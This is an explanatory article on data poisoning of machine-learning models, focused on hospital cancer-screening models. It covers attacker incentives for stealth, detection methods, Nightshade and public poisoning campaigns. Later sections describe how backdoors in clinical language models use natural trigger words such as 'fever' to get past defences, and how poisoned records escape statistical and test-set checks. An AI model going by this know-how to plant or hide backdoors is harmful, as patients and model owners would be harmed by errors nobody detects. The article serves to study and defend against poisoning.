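# Stealth in data poisoning: why attackers hide it, how model owners respond, and what undetected errors cost in medicine

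## What data poisoning is and what it means to detect it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), the attacker controls some of the training data and uses that control to insert new records or modify existing ones. The attacker does not need access to the model itself. Researchers devised the first known example in 2006, against software that derived signatures for recognising computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Research has since extended to image recognition, language models and tabular data in healthcare and finance.

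Data poisoning is a difficult subject largely because attackers usually want the corruption to go unnoticed, and the model owner's options depend on how much they have noticed. Medicine is a good field in which to study this because many people handle the records that medical models use, and the models' errors affect patients.

### The hospital network

Suppose a network of hospitals wants a model that flags scans that may show cancer. Each hospital contributes scans that a radiologist has labelled "suspicious" or "clear". These labelled scans are the training data. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels. The trained model can then be used on new scans. Because it learns what a tumour looks like from the examples rather than from a written rule, anyone who can change the examples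 can change which scans it flags.

Before putting the model into use, the network tests it on scans held back from training, called the test set, and counts how often its answers are right. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, matters particularly here. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 scans with cancer and the model flags 900, a sensitivity of 90%. If an attacker causes the model to miss five more, sensitivity falls to 89.5%, a drop the network could easily attribute to chance. The test set also comes from the same sites as the training data, so a site that sends corrupt scans may be corrupting the test as well.

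The network is the model owner, meaning that it trains and runs the model and decides what to do if it suspects poisoning. A poisoned sample is a training record that an attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. A tired radiologist's wrong label is not poisoning, though it can do similar damage.

The case is invented but plausible. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) open *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* with a similar hypothetical. An insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million (0.025%), and a radiology model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. They note that medical training data can come from hundreds of collection points, including clinics, imaging centres, pathology laboratories and home monitoring devices. Their assumed attacker has no access to the model's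 code or the training infrastructure, but has a job that involves contributing data, such as radiology technician or research coordinator.

### Kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's overall error rate. If a site in the network swapped the labels on thousands of its scans, the model would become worse at finding cancer across all patients. NIST classifies this as an availability attack because a model that makes enough errors is unusable.

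Targeted poisoning causes errors only on cases the attacker chooses. The model might miss one particular patient's cancer but read every other scan as well as before. The attacker can also target a group whose members share some features, such as women under fifty. NIST calls this subpopulation poisoning.

A backdoor is targeted poisoning in which the error appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The network's model might call any scan clear if a small bright square sits in one corner. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages in such an attack. The attacker poisons the training data, and later adds the trigger to the inputs that the model is meant to get wrong. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training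 data and the data the model receives afterwards. That requirement looks weaker if the trigger occurs naturally in the inputs. Abtahi and colleagues mention demographic markers as possible triggers, and a backdoor of that kind is hard to tell apart from targeted poisoning of a subgroup.

In clean-label poisoning, every altered record still carries a label that looks correct. If a central panel of radiologists labels all the network's scans, an attacker at one site can alter only the images. The attacker could change faint details in scans of healthy patients, and the panel would correctly mark them "clear", but the model would still learn a false association from them. The term describes the attacker's method rather than the goal, and NIST lists clean-label versions of indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues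 (2025) also classify attacks separately by goal and by whether the attacker changes the label, the input or both.

### Altering an input after training

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker changes an input to the finished model rather than its training data. For example, an attacker alters one patient's scan, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misreads it. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) cites experiments in which imperceptible changes fooled models that diagnose skin cancer from images and models that predict death from patient records.

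The difference affects what the owner does next. An evasion attack alters one scan, so the owner can discard it and scan the patient again, and the model is unharmed. Poisoning alters the model's parameters, so every site that runs the model has the fault. Abtahi and colleagues stress that the resulting errors look like the model's ordinary output, since the scan itself may be normal.

Backdoors are hard to distinguish from attacks on a running system because they involve a doctored input as well as doctored training data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a health system can mistake a defect planted before deployment for an attack on the running system. A hospital that made this mistake would tighten its screening of inputs and keep the defective model.

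### Three meanings of "detected"

"Detected" can mean that the model's owner knows poisoning happened, knows which samples are poisoned, or knows who poisoned them. Each kind of knowledge allows different responses.

Some tools assess only the model as a whole. NIST describes one, a second model trained on thousands of specially trained example models to tell backdoored models from clean ones. If such a tool flagged the network's cancer model, the network could withdraw it, return to human reading and recheck scans that the model had passed as clear. It could also try to repair the model directly. But it could not remove the bad scans from the training set, because it would not know which they were. To retrain, it would have to use only data from sources it trusts for other reasons and discard the rest.

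Once the owner knows which samples are poisoned, it can remove them, retrain the model, and check whether any other model was trained on the same scans. An owner can also remove poisoned samples without knowing that an attack took place. One early method that NIST describes adds each sample to the training set in turn and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. This method excludes harmful labels whether they come from sabotage or carelessness, and the owner would record both as poor data.

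This is not specific to one method. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without a further assumption about the attack. Suppose a specialist cancer centre has a scanner that prints its own mark in the corner of every image. The model could learn to rely on the mark with no attacker involved. The network could not establish intent from the data alone and would need other evidence, such as access logs or a confession.

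An owner who knows who poisoned the data can shut out that contributor, distrust everything else the contributor sent, warn other institutions and go to the police. But the network may trace a batch of scans to one hospital without learning whether a technician there altered them or an outsider used the technician's account. Attribution is harder still in federated learning, where each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. Abtahi and colleagues expect that a compromised hospital would be very difficult to identify there.

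The three kinds of knowledge need not come in this order. Abtahi and colleagues list disclosure by an insider among the ways poisoning might be discovered, and an insider could name the culprit before anyone has found a poisoned scan.

### When the checks happen

An owner can look for poisoning in the data before training, in the model before use, and in its results once it is used in the clinic.

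Checks on the data look for samples that differ from their neighbours. Some look for outliers, while others group samples by how a model represents them internally and look for a suspicious cluster. When these checks work, they identify the suspect samples before the model is used with patients. According to NIST, they work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. Developers can also record where the data came from at this stage. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers who train a language model on clinical notes document which systems and periods the notes came from, so that the notes can be traced later.

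Model owners usually check a finished model with a test set, which catches only the problems it measures. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a simulation by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. More specialised methods include searching for a small pattern that reliably flips the model's answer, which would be the trigger of a backdoor. Goh and colleagues propose two gates in sequence for hospitals, the first on the provenance of the data and the second on the integrity of the model, including tests for backdoors. They recommend that hospitals escalate a model that fails the second gate rather than simply reject it, since the failure may point to an attack built to pass the earlier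 checks.

Once the model is in clinical use, the owner can track the same performance measures on real patients. NIST considers this usually enough to reveal indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers the measures substantially, but adds that detecting an attack at this stage may be less desirable than preventing it. For a cancer model, the measures also arrive late, because the owner learns of a missed tumour when another reader finds it or the patient returns ill. The owner must then work backwards from these errors to decide whether the model is at fault and, if so, which training scans caused the errors.

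### The evidence so far

Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) gave an early account of data poisoning in medicine in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Earlier attacks had often exploited one specific learning algorithm. They developed a procedure that generates new records for an attacker to add to the training set, whatever algorithm the owner uses. The added records could make the model put more patients into a particular class, or simply make more errors. They tested the procedure on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets and reported that it was effective. They also proposed a countermeasure based on tracking accuracy.

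The study's more worrying finding is how little the attacker has to know. The procedure worked when the attacker had only statistics of the training data, and in some cases with no access to the data at all, although less effectively. It applied both to fixed datasets and to ones that grow over time. In the hospital network, somebody who can submit scans but has never seen the other sites' contributions could therefore carry out the attack, particularly if the network retrains its model as new scans come in.

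These experiments used datasets and put no patients at risk, and nearly everything known about poisoning in medicine comes from similar work. Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies and state that the success rates they report come from laboratory conditions. Some of their figures for medical imaging models rest largely on standard collections of everyday photographs, with only some medical datasets included. They describe their eight healthcare scenarios as "not documented incidents", and their estimates of detection time are expert judgement. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said that such attacks are not happening in healthcare now and that the cases are hypothetical.

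A few real poisoning attacks have occurred outside medicine. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016; campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples submitted to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. A cancer model that trains once on a closed archive is a harder target, and NIST says that poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, calls the poisoning of very large training sets "increasingly practical", but that statement refers to data scraped from the open web. Hospital archives are not open in that way, so the threat to them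 comes mainly from people who already have access.

As of October 2026, searches of the web, PubMed and news coverage had found no documented case in which deliberate poisoning of a medical model harmed a patient. The searches did not cover AI incident databases, so they could have missed a case recorded only there. Part of the reason for the absence is probably that the attack is difficult and few people have a reason to try it. But the absence is less reassuring than it sounds, because a hospital might not recognize poisoning. In the scenario that Abtahi and colleagues describe, the missed cancers raise no immediate alarm because they resemble familiar disparities in care. A real hospital that attributed missed cancers to those disparities would have no poisoning incident to report.

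## Why an attacker usually wants poisoning to stay unnoticed

Poisoned scans in an archive can harm patients only after the hospital network trains a model on them and radiologists use that model, which may then fail to flag a cancer. An attacker who wants the model to make errors therefore gains nothing on the day the scans go in and has to wait for both steps.

The network can stop the attack whenever it learns of it. It can discard outputs, meaning it stops relying on the model's past or future results. It can also cleanse the dataset by removing or correcting the suspected poisoned samples and then retraining or repairing the model. If either response works, the model's errors stop reaching patients.

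Discovery therefore prevents the attacker from gaining anything further. The attacker gains nothing if the network finds the poisoned scans before training, but if it finds them after the model has been in use for eight months, the attacker has already caused eight months of errors, and withdrawing the model does not undo a late diagnosis.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, make this argument about models that predict a number, such as a house price. They write that an owner who detects poisoning may discard the training set, "thwarting the attack entirely". They contrast this with attacks that defenders often discover too late to intervene, such as flooding a system until it stops working, stealing data or damaging computer-controlled machinery. A thief who has copied a hospital's patient records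 still has them after the hospital notices, whereas someone who has poisoned its training data may not have gained anything by then.

They also criticise earlier research on such models for mostly assuming that attackers care only about doing as much damage as possible. They accept that a stealthy attack may require more resources and achieve less than an unconstrained one, but expect it to do more damage in practice because owners are less likely to catch it. This argument is based on incentives, and too few real cases of poisoning have come to light to check it against what attackers generally do. The known cases are also probably a biased sample, since the best-hidden attacks would be missing.

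The argument also depends on the attacker needing the poisoning to keep working over time. Someone who wants the model to miss one particular patient's cancer needs the poisoning to stay hidden only until the radiologist has acted on that scan. After that, discovery does this attacker little harm beyond the risk of blame. The argument also depends on the owner responding to the discovery. A hospital with weak evidence of poisoning and no replacement for the model might keep using it, and the attacker would then lose much less.

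Several of the attackers that Abtahi and colleagues describe would need a lot of time. They suggest that an insurer might bias triage to pay out less, or a drug company might steer prescriptions towards its own products, and in both cases the money would come in patient by patient. In their most elaborate scenario, a group pays 200 to 500 people to pose as patients over 12 to 18 months, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000, and gains nothing until the health system retrains its models on the resulting records. If the health system noticed the scheme in the tenth month, the group would have spent most of the money without any benefit.

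### A worked example

Suppose one attacker poisons the network's data blatantly and another does it stealthily. The numbers here are invented, and each attacker's gain is in arbitrary units over twelve months. Blatant poison causes more errors and gains the attacker 10 units a month, compared with 4 for stealthy poison. But blatant poison has only a 0.1 chance of passing the network's checks before the model goes into use, compared with 0.8 for stealthy poison. After that, the network has a 0.5 chance each month of finding blatant poison and a 0.1 chance of finding stealthy poison. The attacker's gains stop after the month in which the network finds the poison.

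The poison is active in a given month only if it passed the first checks and escaped discovery in every earlier month. For stealthy poison, the chance of this is 0.8 in the first month, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the second, 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 in the third, and so on. The sum of these twelve chances is the expected number of months of effect. Multiplying it by the monthly gain gives the expected gain. For a monthly gain g, a chance p of passing the first checks and a monthly chance q of discovery, the expected gain is

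g × p × (1 − (1 − q)^12) / q

| | Blatant poison | Stealthy poison |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per month while active | 10 | 4 |
| Chance of passing the first checks | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of discovery in each later month | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected months of effect, out of 12 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected gain over 12 months | about 2 | about 23 |

The stealthy attacker does less than half as much damage per month but can expect more than eleven times the total gain, mostly because stealthy poison passes the first checks more often. If blatant poison passed them as often, its expected gain would rise from 2 to 16. That is still less than the stealthy attacker's 23, because the network would usually find the blatant poison within two months of use.

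An attacker gains from stealth only when the owner looks for poison. If the network made no checks before or after putting the model into use, the blatant attacker would collect 120 over the year and the stealthy attacker 48.

Impatient attackers also have less reason to hide. Suppose the network skips the first checks but keeps the same monthly chances of discovery. Blatant poison then stays ahead until stealthy poison overtakes it in the seventh month. This may explain why the users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay were not subtle. They could see the effect almost at once and had little to lose if Microsoft noticed the following week.

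### Keeping access and avoiding blame

The example so far allows each attacker one attempt. An insider who contributes scans every month has more to lose from being caught, because the network will accept nothing more from that person once it knows who sent the poisoned scans.

Now suppose that the network removes any poison it finds but never learns who sent it, and that it retrains the model every month. The attacker can then submit a new batch after every failure. Over twelve months, this continued access doubles the stealthy attacker's expected gain from 23 to about 46 and raises the blatant attacker's from 2 to about 20. An attacker whom the network cannot identify therefore has less need to hide the samples themselves. This may happen in federated learning, where Abtahi and colleagues expect a compromised hospital to be very hard to identify.

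An attacker whom the network identifies may also lose a job or face prosecution. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) claim in *Poison Forensics* that the risk of being caught is a strong deterrent. Their traceback tool works back from an observed error to the training samples, or the contributor, that caused it. They reason that attackers can keep adjusting their methods until one gets past a defence, and lose little each time they fail. With traceback, failure can have serious consequences, because the owner can hold the attacker accountable if the tool works even once.

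This is plausible, but Shan and colleagues tested how accurately their tool finds poisoned samples, not whether it discourages attackers. They took the idea of deterrence from computer security more generally. There are reasons to think that traceback would deter some attackers much more than others.

The worked example can include a penalty. Suppose the network has a one in ten chance of identifying the attacker each time it discovers poison, and punishment would reduce the attacker's gain by 100. The expected penalty for each discovery is then 10. Over the year, the network is almost certain to find the blatant poison, so the blatant attacker's expected gain falls from 2 to about −8 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The network finds the stealthy poison with probability 0.77 (0.2 at the first checks and 0.57 afterwards), so the stealthy attacker's expected gain falls only from 23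 to about 15. To deter the stealthy attacker as well, the network would have to identify the culprit in about 30% of discoveries.

A moderate risk of punishment could therefore lead attackers to hide their poisoning without persuading them to stop. Traceback also starts only after somebody notices an error. If the cancers the model misses look like ordinary misses, nobody will investigate, and traceback will pose no risk to the attacker.

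After identifying the poisoned samples, the owner must also work out who supplied them. Shan and colleagues say that this requires accurate, tamper-resistant records of where each training sample came from, and that keeping such records is an open problem. They also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which the attacker arranges an error so that the tool blames an innocent data provider. An attacker who could frame another hospital this way would have little to fear from traceback, and might even welcome it. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the tool's findings before anyone makes a lasting decision.

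### Attackers who want the errors noticed

Everything so far assumes that discovery hurts the attacker. That is wrong if the attacker wants people to stop trusting the model.

Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues noted in 2015 that false diagnoses may lead users to distrust a machine-learning system and even abandon it, and that a false positive can distress a patient. They described these as harms of poisoning, but an attacker could also intend them. Abtahi and colleagues list two such possible motives, sabotaging an institution by making its AI unreliable and gaining an advantage by undermining a rival health care system.

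An attacker with this aim has a reason to prefer false alarms to missed cancers. Further tests can show within weeks that a flagged patient is healthy, and if this happens often enough, radiologists will start ignoring the model. A missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more, and the hospital may attribute it to the difficulty of the case.

Even this attacker may not want the owner to find the poison. Radiologists can lose confidence in a model that is often wrong, whether or not they know why. If the network finds the poisoned samples, it can remove them, retrain the model and tell its radiologists that it has fixed the problem. Unexplained errors might do more lasting damage to trust. But news that someone had tampered with one dataset could make staff suspicious of every other model the network runs. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how quickly the network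 could show that the repair had worked.

Discovery can also serve an attacker who wants to waste the owner's time and money. The American research organisation MITRE keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes attackers who poison part of a dataset to make it less useful, reduce trust and make users waste resources correcting errors. A companion entry, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, concerns attackers who degrade a model's performance through the inputs they give it. The victim may then have to pay both to try to repair the system and to do by hand the work it was supposed to automate. For the hospital network, that would mean paying data specialists to examine the archive while radiologists went back to reading every scan unaided. These entries define types of attack and are not reports of incidents.

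### Nightshade

The best-developed example of poisoning that can succeed by being discovered comes from art. Companies train image generators on pictures collected from the web, often without the artists' permission. Artists can join opt-out lists or post instructions on their websites against automated collection, but companies can ignore both, and nobody can reliably tell when they do.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) offers artists a stronger measure. The tool makes small changes to a picture that people mostly do not notice but that mislead a model trained on it. A model that learned from enough altered pictures of dogs might produce a cat when a user asked for a dog. Three of its developers, Shawn Shan, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao, had earlier worked on *Poison Forensics*, a tool for catching poisoners. In a University of Chicago podcast, Zhao said that Nightshade was meant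 to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

Nightshade exploits how thinly a large dataset covers any one subject. Shan and colleagues examined 600 million captioned images and found that more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. An attacker therefore has to outweigh only the images for the chosen concept, not the whole collection. In the researchers' experiments on Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, 100 poisoned images for one concept made the model produce the wrong thing in 85% of the targeted cases, and 200 images raised this to 96%. The attack also affected closely related concepts, so a user could not avoid the problem by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog".

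Many artists acting separately could do wider damage. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model got worse at requests that nobody had targeted. A score for how well its images matched the requests fell from 0.33 to 0.24, compared with 0.20 for random noise.

The researchers also tested whether model owners could filter the images out. A common filter, which checks whether a picture matches its caption, caught 89% of crudely mislabelled images but only 47% of Nightshade images, while wrongly rejecting 10% of clean images in both cases. Removing the Nightshade images it caught reduced the attack's success by less than four percentage points. The false alarms would also remove about 60 million images from a collection of 600 million.

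Shan and colleagues point out that if a company's filter detects the pictures altered by Nightshade, the company will leave them out of its training data, so Nightshade would then act as a "do-not-train" filter. Detection still serves the artist, who wanted the company to stop using the work. If the company misses the pictures, its model gets worse.

Nightshade hides its changes partly because artists still want people to enjoy their pictures. According to MediaNama (2024), the developers cautioned that the changes are more visible in artworks with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Hiding the changes also serves the developers' financial goal. They said they wanted to make training on unlicensed data more expensive, so that companies would find it worthwhile to pay for licences. A company that could easily recognise altered pictures would skip them and keep taking everyone else's. If it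 could also undo the changes, it could train on the altered pictures too, and the artist would have gained nothing. The developers expect companies to find ways around the tool eventually.

The tool's developers told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it. They released the tool to the public, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The companies therefore know that altered pictures are circulating, but the developers have not told them which ones.

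### Announced campaigns

Some campaigns against AI companies work in the same half-open way, but with much more hostile aims. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to feed corrupted data to companies' web crawlers, the programs that automatically copy web pages for use as training data. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber reports that the project's website asks visitors to store the corrupted data, pass it on and help get it into training datasets. The participants don't believe regulation will work and see sabotage as the only way to halt AI development.

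The project has to be public to recruit these helpers, but this also means the companies can learn about it and stop collecting from the project's own website. Copies that volunteers spread across other websites are harder to avoid, which may be why the project asks for help with distribution.

Other groups recruit openly too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community about data poisoning that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. According to the article, misinformation groups like this one disguise false claims as the kind of first-person accounts that AI companies like to collect. The groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That may not have been data poisoning in the strict sense, because AI search summaries commonly draw on web pages that the system looks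 up when a user asks a question, and misleading them this way doesn't require changing the model. The follower count is also a poor guide to how many people plant false material.

It is unclear how much damage such campaigns can do. Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, reported a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a few hundred documents were enough to poison even very large models. So a company cannot dismiss an announced campaign just because its training set is enormous. But these campaigns mostly aim to make a model worse in general, which is harder than planting one specific fault. For image classifiers, Shan and colleagues cite earlier research in which indiscriminate poisoning required about 20% of the training data. Futurism says only that Poison Fountain could in theory cause serious trouble at a large enough scale.

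A campaign of this kind could also harm people its members never meant to affect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". For example, a hospital with no part in the dispute could be affected if it buys a language model trained on web text. The campaigners would gain nothing from errors in the hospital's records and might never hear of them.

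An attacker can announce that poison exists without revealing which samples carry it. Suppose the hospital network receives an anonymous message saying that someone has altered 200 of its million training scans. If the message lists the scans, the network can remove them and retrain the model, which ends the attack. If it does not, the network has to examine a million scans, discard them all or keep using a model it no longer trusts. An extortionist could exploit this by offering to sell the list. The scheme would work only if the network believed the poison was there and could not find the scans on its own. Even a hoax could do harm, because the network would have to pay for the search whether or not anyone had altered a scan.

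### How valuable discovery has to be

Suppose the attacker in the worked example also gains A from discovery itself, perhaps because the network abandons the model. The network is almost certain to find the blatant poison within the year, so the blatant attacker's expected total is about 2 + A. The network finds the stealthy poison with probability 0.77, so the stealthy attacker's expected total is about 23 + 0.77A. Blatant poison becomes the better choice once A exceeds about 93.

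That is about four times what the stealthy attacker expects to gain from a whole year of errors. The threshold is high because stealthy poison is usually discovered within the year, so the stealthy attacker usually collects A as well as the gain from the errors. Blatant poison is only somewhat more likely to be discovered.

The threshold is lower for an attacker who cares less about the errors. If the errors were worth a tenth as much to both attackers, blatant poison would be the better choice once A exceeded about 9. If they were worth nothing, any gain from discovery would be enough. An artist who uses Nightshade mainly to keep pictures out of training data is close to this case. But companies already ignore requests not to use pictures, so a visible label on each picture would need to include a threat.

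The timing of discovery also matters. The figure of 93 assumes that the attacker gains A even if the network catches the poison at the first checks. That is reasonable for an artist, whose picture the company then leaves out. It is less reasonable for someone who wants to discredit a hospital, because the hospital could delete the scans before training without any patient or journalist hearing about them. If A comes only from discovery after the model is in use, the blatant attacker has a 0.1 chance of gaining it and the stealthy attacker a 0.57 chance, so stealthy poison is the better choice however large A is.

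## The different ways poisoning can escape notice

Whether poisoning escapes notice depends on which checks the model's owner makes, so calling an attack "undetectable" means little without naming the check it escaped. A program that compares each scan with the rest of the archive may flag one that no radiologist would question. A model that passes the hospital network's usual test may fail when tested on the patients the poisoning affects.

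Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers for *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that researchers use "stealthiness" to mean different things. Some mean that the poisoned samples are hard to detect. Others mean that the attacker alters very few samples, keeps the labels correct or leaves the model's ordinary performance intact. An attack can have one of these properties without the others. For example, one page of gibberish among a million clinical notes is a very small change, but anyone who opens it will see that something is wrong.

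### Samples that look normal to a person

Someone who opens a training record can check whether it looks real and whether the label fits. Clean-label poisoning passes the label check by definition. An altered patient record is harder to make look real than an altered photograph, because its values constrain one another. Joe and colleagues point out that a patient's height cannot be negative and will not change within a few hours. In their 2022 study, they avoided this problem by using the pattern of missing values as the trigger.

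The researchers used MIMIC-III, a public database covering 38,597 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their models used data from a patient's first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Each record was a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, such as blood pressure. Staff cannot measure everything every hour, so on average 57% of the cells were empty. Before training, a program filled the gaps with the patient's last known value or a standard one. It also made a second grid recording which values staff had measured, because this information makes the predictions more accurate. The trigger was a particular pattern in this second grid.

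A random pattern of gaps looked unlike a real intensive care record, so the researchers generated patterns that imitated real ones. They then scored how similar pairs of patterns were. When they compared real patterns with generated ones, 45% of the pairs scored above the median for pairs of real patterns, close to the 50% of real pairs that do so by definition. The imitations were about as similar to real patterns as real patterns were to each other. The researchers concluded that a human inspector would be unlikely to notice the imitations, but they based this on the similarity score rather than on a trial with inspectors.

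Other checks should have caught these records easily. The attack changed the labels, for example by marking survivors as dead, so anyone who compared the labels with the hospital's register of deaths would have found the mismatch. The poisoned records also shared the same pattern across all 816 cells, which a program searching for duplicates should find even though a person reading one record at a time would miss it.

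Early backdoors in text often used nonsense triggers such as "cf", which a reader would notice. Later work has hidden triggers in ordinary clinical language. In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to sort symptom descriptions into 22 conditions, and poisoned the training data so that the word "fever" pushed the models towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure.

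They then tried several defences and measured the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model made the intended error. One defence looks for words whose removal makes a sentence read more naturally. For the model MobileBERT, it reduced the success rate of nonsense triggers from 100% to about 5% on two standard collections of film reviews and news. It reduced the success rate of "fever" only from 96% to 68%, because the word reads naturally in a list of symptoms.

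Afane and colleagues' own defence, SCOUT, looks for words that strongly influence the model, whether or not they look out of place. It trains a temporary model, removes each word in turn from the records with a suspect diagnosis, and measures how much the model's score for that diagnosis falls. It averages these effects over the whole dataset and discards the records that contain the most influential words. This reduced the success rate of the trigger "fever" on the same model, but only to 25%. SCOUT also always flags a fixed top share of words, so it would discard some records from a clean dataset too, including records with words that really do point to the diagnosis.

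### Samples that are statistically ordinary

An owner can also check whether the dataset as a whole has the right statistics. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) ranks attacks by how much information about the clean data a simple detector would need to catch them.

A level-0 attack changes the number of samples, so an owner who knows how many there should be can catch it by counting. A level-1 attack changes the distribution of one feature, such as the share of patients who smoke. To catch it, the owner needs to know the correct distribution of each feature. A level-2 attack changes the relation between two features without changing the distribution of either one. To catch it, the owner needs to know how often every pair of features should occur together.

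Suppose the network holds 1,000 patient records that give smoking status and whether the patient has lung cancer. An attacker changes the smoking status in 120 of them, relabeling 60 smokers with cancer as non-smokers and 60 non-smokers without cancer as smokers. In this invented table, arrows point from the true numbers to the altered ones.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 160 → 100 | 340 → 400 | 500 |
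| Non-smokers | 40 → 100 | 460 → 400 | 500 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

There are still 1,000 patients, of whom half smoke and 20% have cancer, so checks for level-0 and level-1 attacks find nothing. Every cancer diagnosis is also still correct. But the share of smokers with cancer has fallen from 32% to 20%, and the share of non-smokers has risen from 8% to 20%. A model trained on these records would learn that smoking is unrelated to lung cancer.

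Mohus and colleagues measure this kind of change with a correlation coefficient. Let p₁₁ be the share of patients who smoke and have cancer, p₀₀ the share with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only one of the two. If s is the overall share of smokers and c the overall share with cancer, the correlation is

(p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(s(1 − s)c(1 − c))

The attack doesn't change s or c, so the denominator stays at 0.2. The numerator falls from 0.06 to 0, which lowers the correlation from 0.3 to 0.

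Any doctor who saw the altered table would know something was wrong, because the link between smoking and lung cancer is well known. A less familiar link, perhaps between a drug and a blood test result, could disappear without surprising anyone.

Mohus and colleagues consider it infeasible to check every pair of features, partly because the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. This argument is convincing for images, which have countless possible features, but less so for a table of patient data. The 17 measurements in the intensive care records form only 136 pairs, which a computer could check almost instantly if the owner had trustworthy figures for comparison.

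An owner without such figures could use the defence that Mohus and colleagues propose, which measures the association between every pair of labelled features and flags the extreme values. They acknowledge that some genuine associations will be stronger than the false ones. The defence would probably also miss the smoking example, because most pairs of features are only weakly associated and a link that an attacker has erased would not look extreme.

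The researchers experimented on generators of face and recipe images rather than medical models, training ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. With one type of generator, poisoning raised the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick in the generated faces from 0.13 to 0.48, without making either feature significantly more or less common.

The lack of a statistically significant shift is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because the models varied so much. In one comparison, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across the twenty models, so only a large shift would have been significant. The strongest version of the attack on that feature also replaced 58% of the training images. An owner with an earlier copy of the dataset could have seen the attack immediately by comparing the two.

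### Models whose test scores do not change

If an owner misses the poisoned samples, testing the finished model will not reveal the backdoor unless the test set contains the trigger. *BAPLe++* (2026), a study of backdoors in large medical models that users adapt to their own tasks, notes that standard validation uses only clean data. Adding more cases to the test set does not help if they are all clean too.

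The attacks in *BAPLe++* also escape any check that looks only for changes to the large model's parameters, because they leave those parameters intact. The backdoor is instead in a learned prompt, a small set of numbers that users can add to the model to adapt it to a task. A user might get such a prompt from a dishonest service or a public website.

Joe and colleagues measured how little a backdoor can affect a model's results on an ordinary test. They trained a linear model and three neural networks, repeating each experiment ten times, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it separated patients who died from those who survived. With 2% of the training records poisoned, scores on clean test records fell by about 0.01 on average. On records with the trigger, scores fell by as much as 0.45, and the models did worse than random guessing. The attack needed even less poison against the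 linear model, succeeding on 98% of the records with the trigger when 0.4% of the training records were altered.

The researchers also checked whether the predicted risks of death still matched the actual death rates. The largest difference between a clean and a poisoned model was 0.04, which an owner could easily overlook.

A larger attack was easier to notice. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the records to make dying patients look like survivors, the models also did worse on the clean test. Deaths made up only 13.5% of the training records, so relabelling that many left the models with too few examples of deaths to learn from. Joe and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective if the owner does not include the grid of missing values in the model's inputs.

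That study used small models and a single hospital's records. Researchers have since planted backdoors in language models that read clinical notes. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes one that leaves the model's predictions correct unless nonsense letters such as "cf" appear in the notes. A clean test set would not reveal the backdoor, though a person reading the altered notes might well spot the letters. The attacker also interferes with the training procedure, which requires more access than an ordinary data contributor has.

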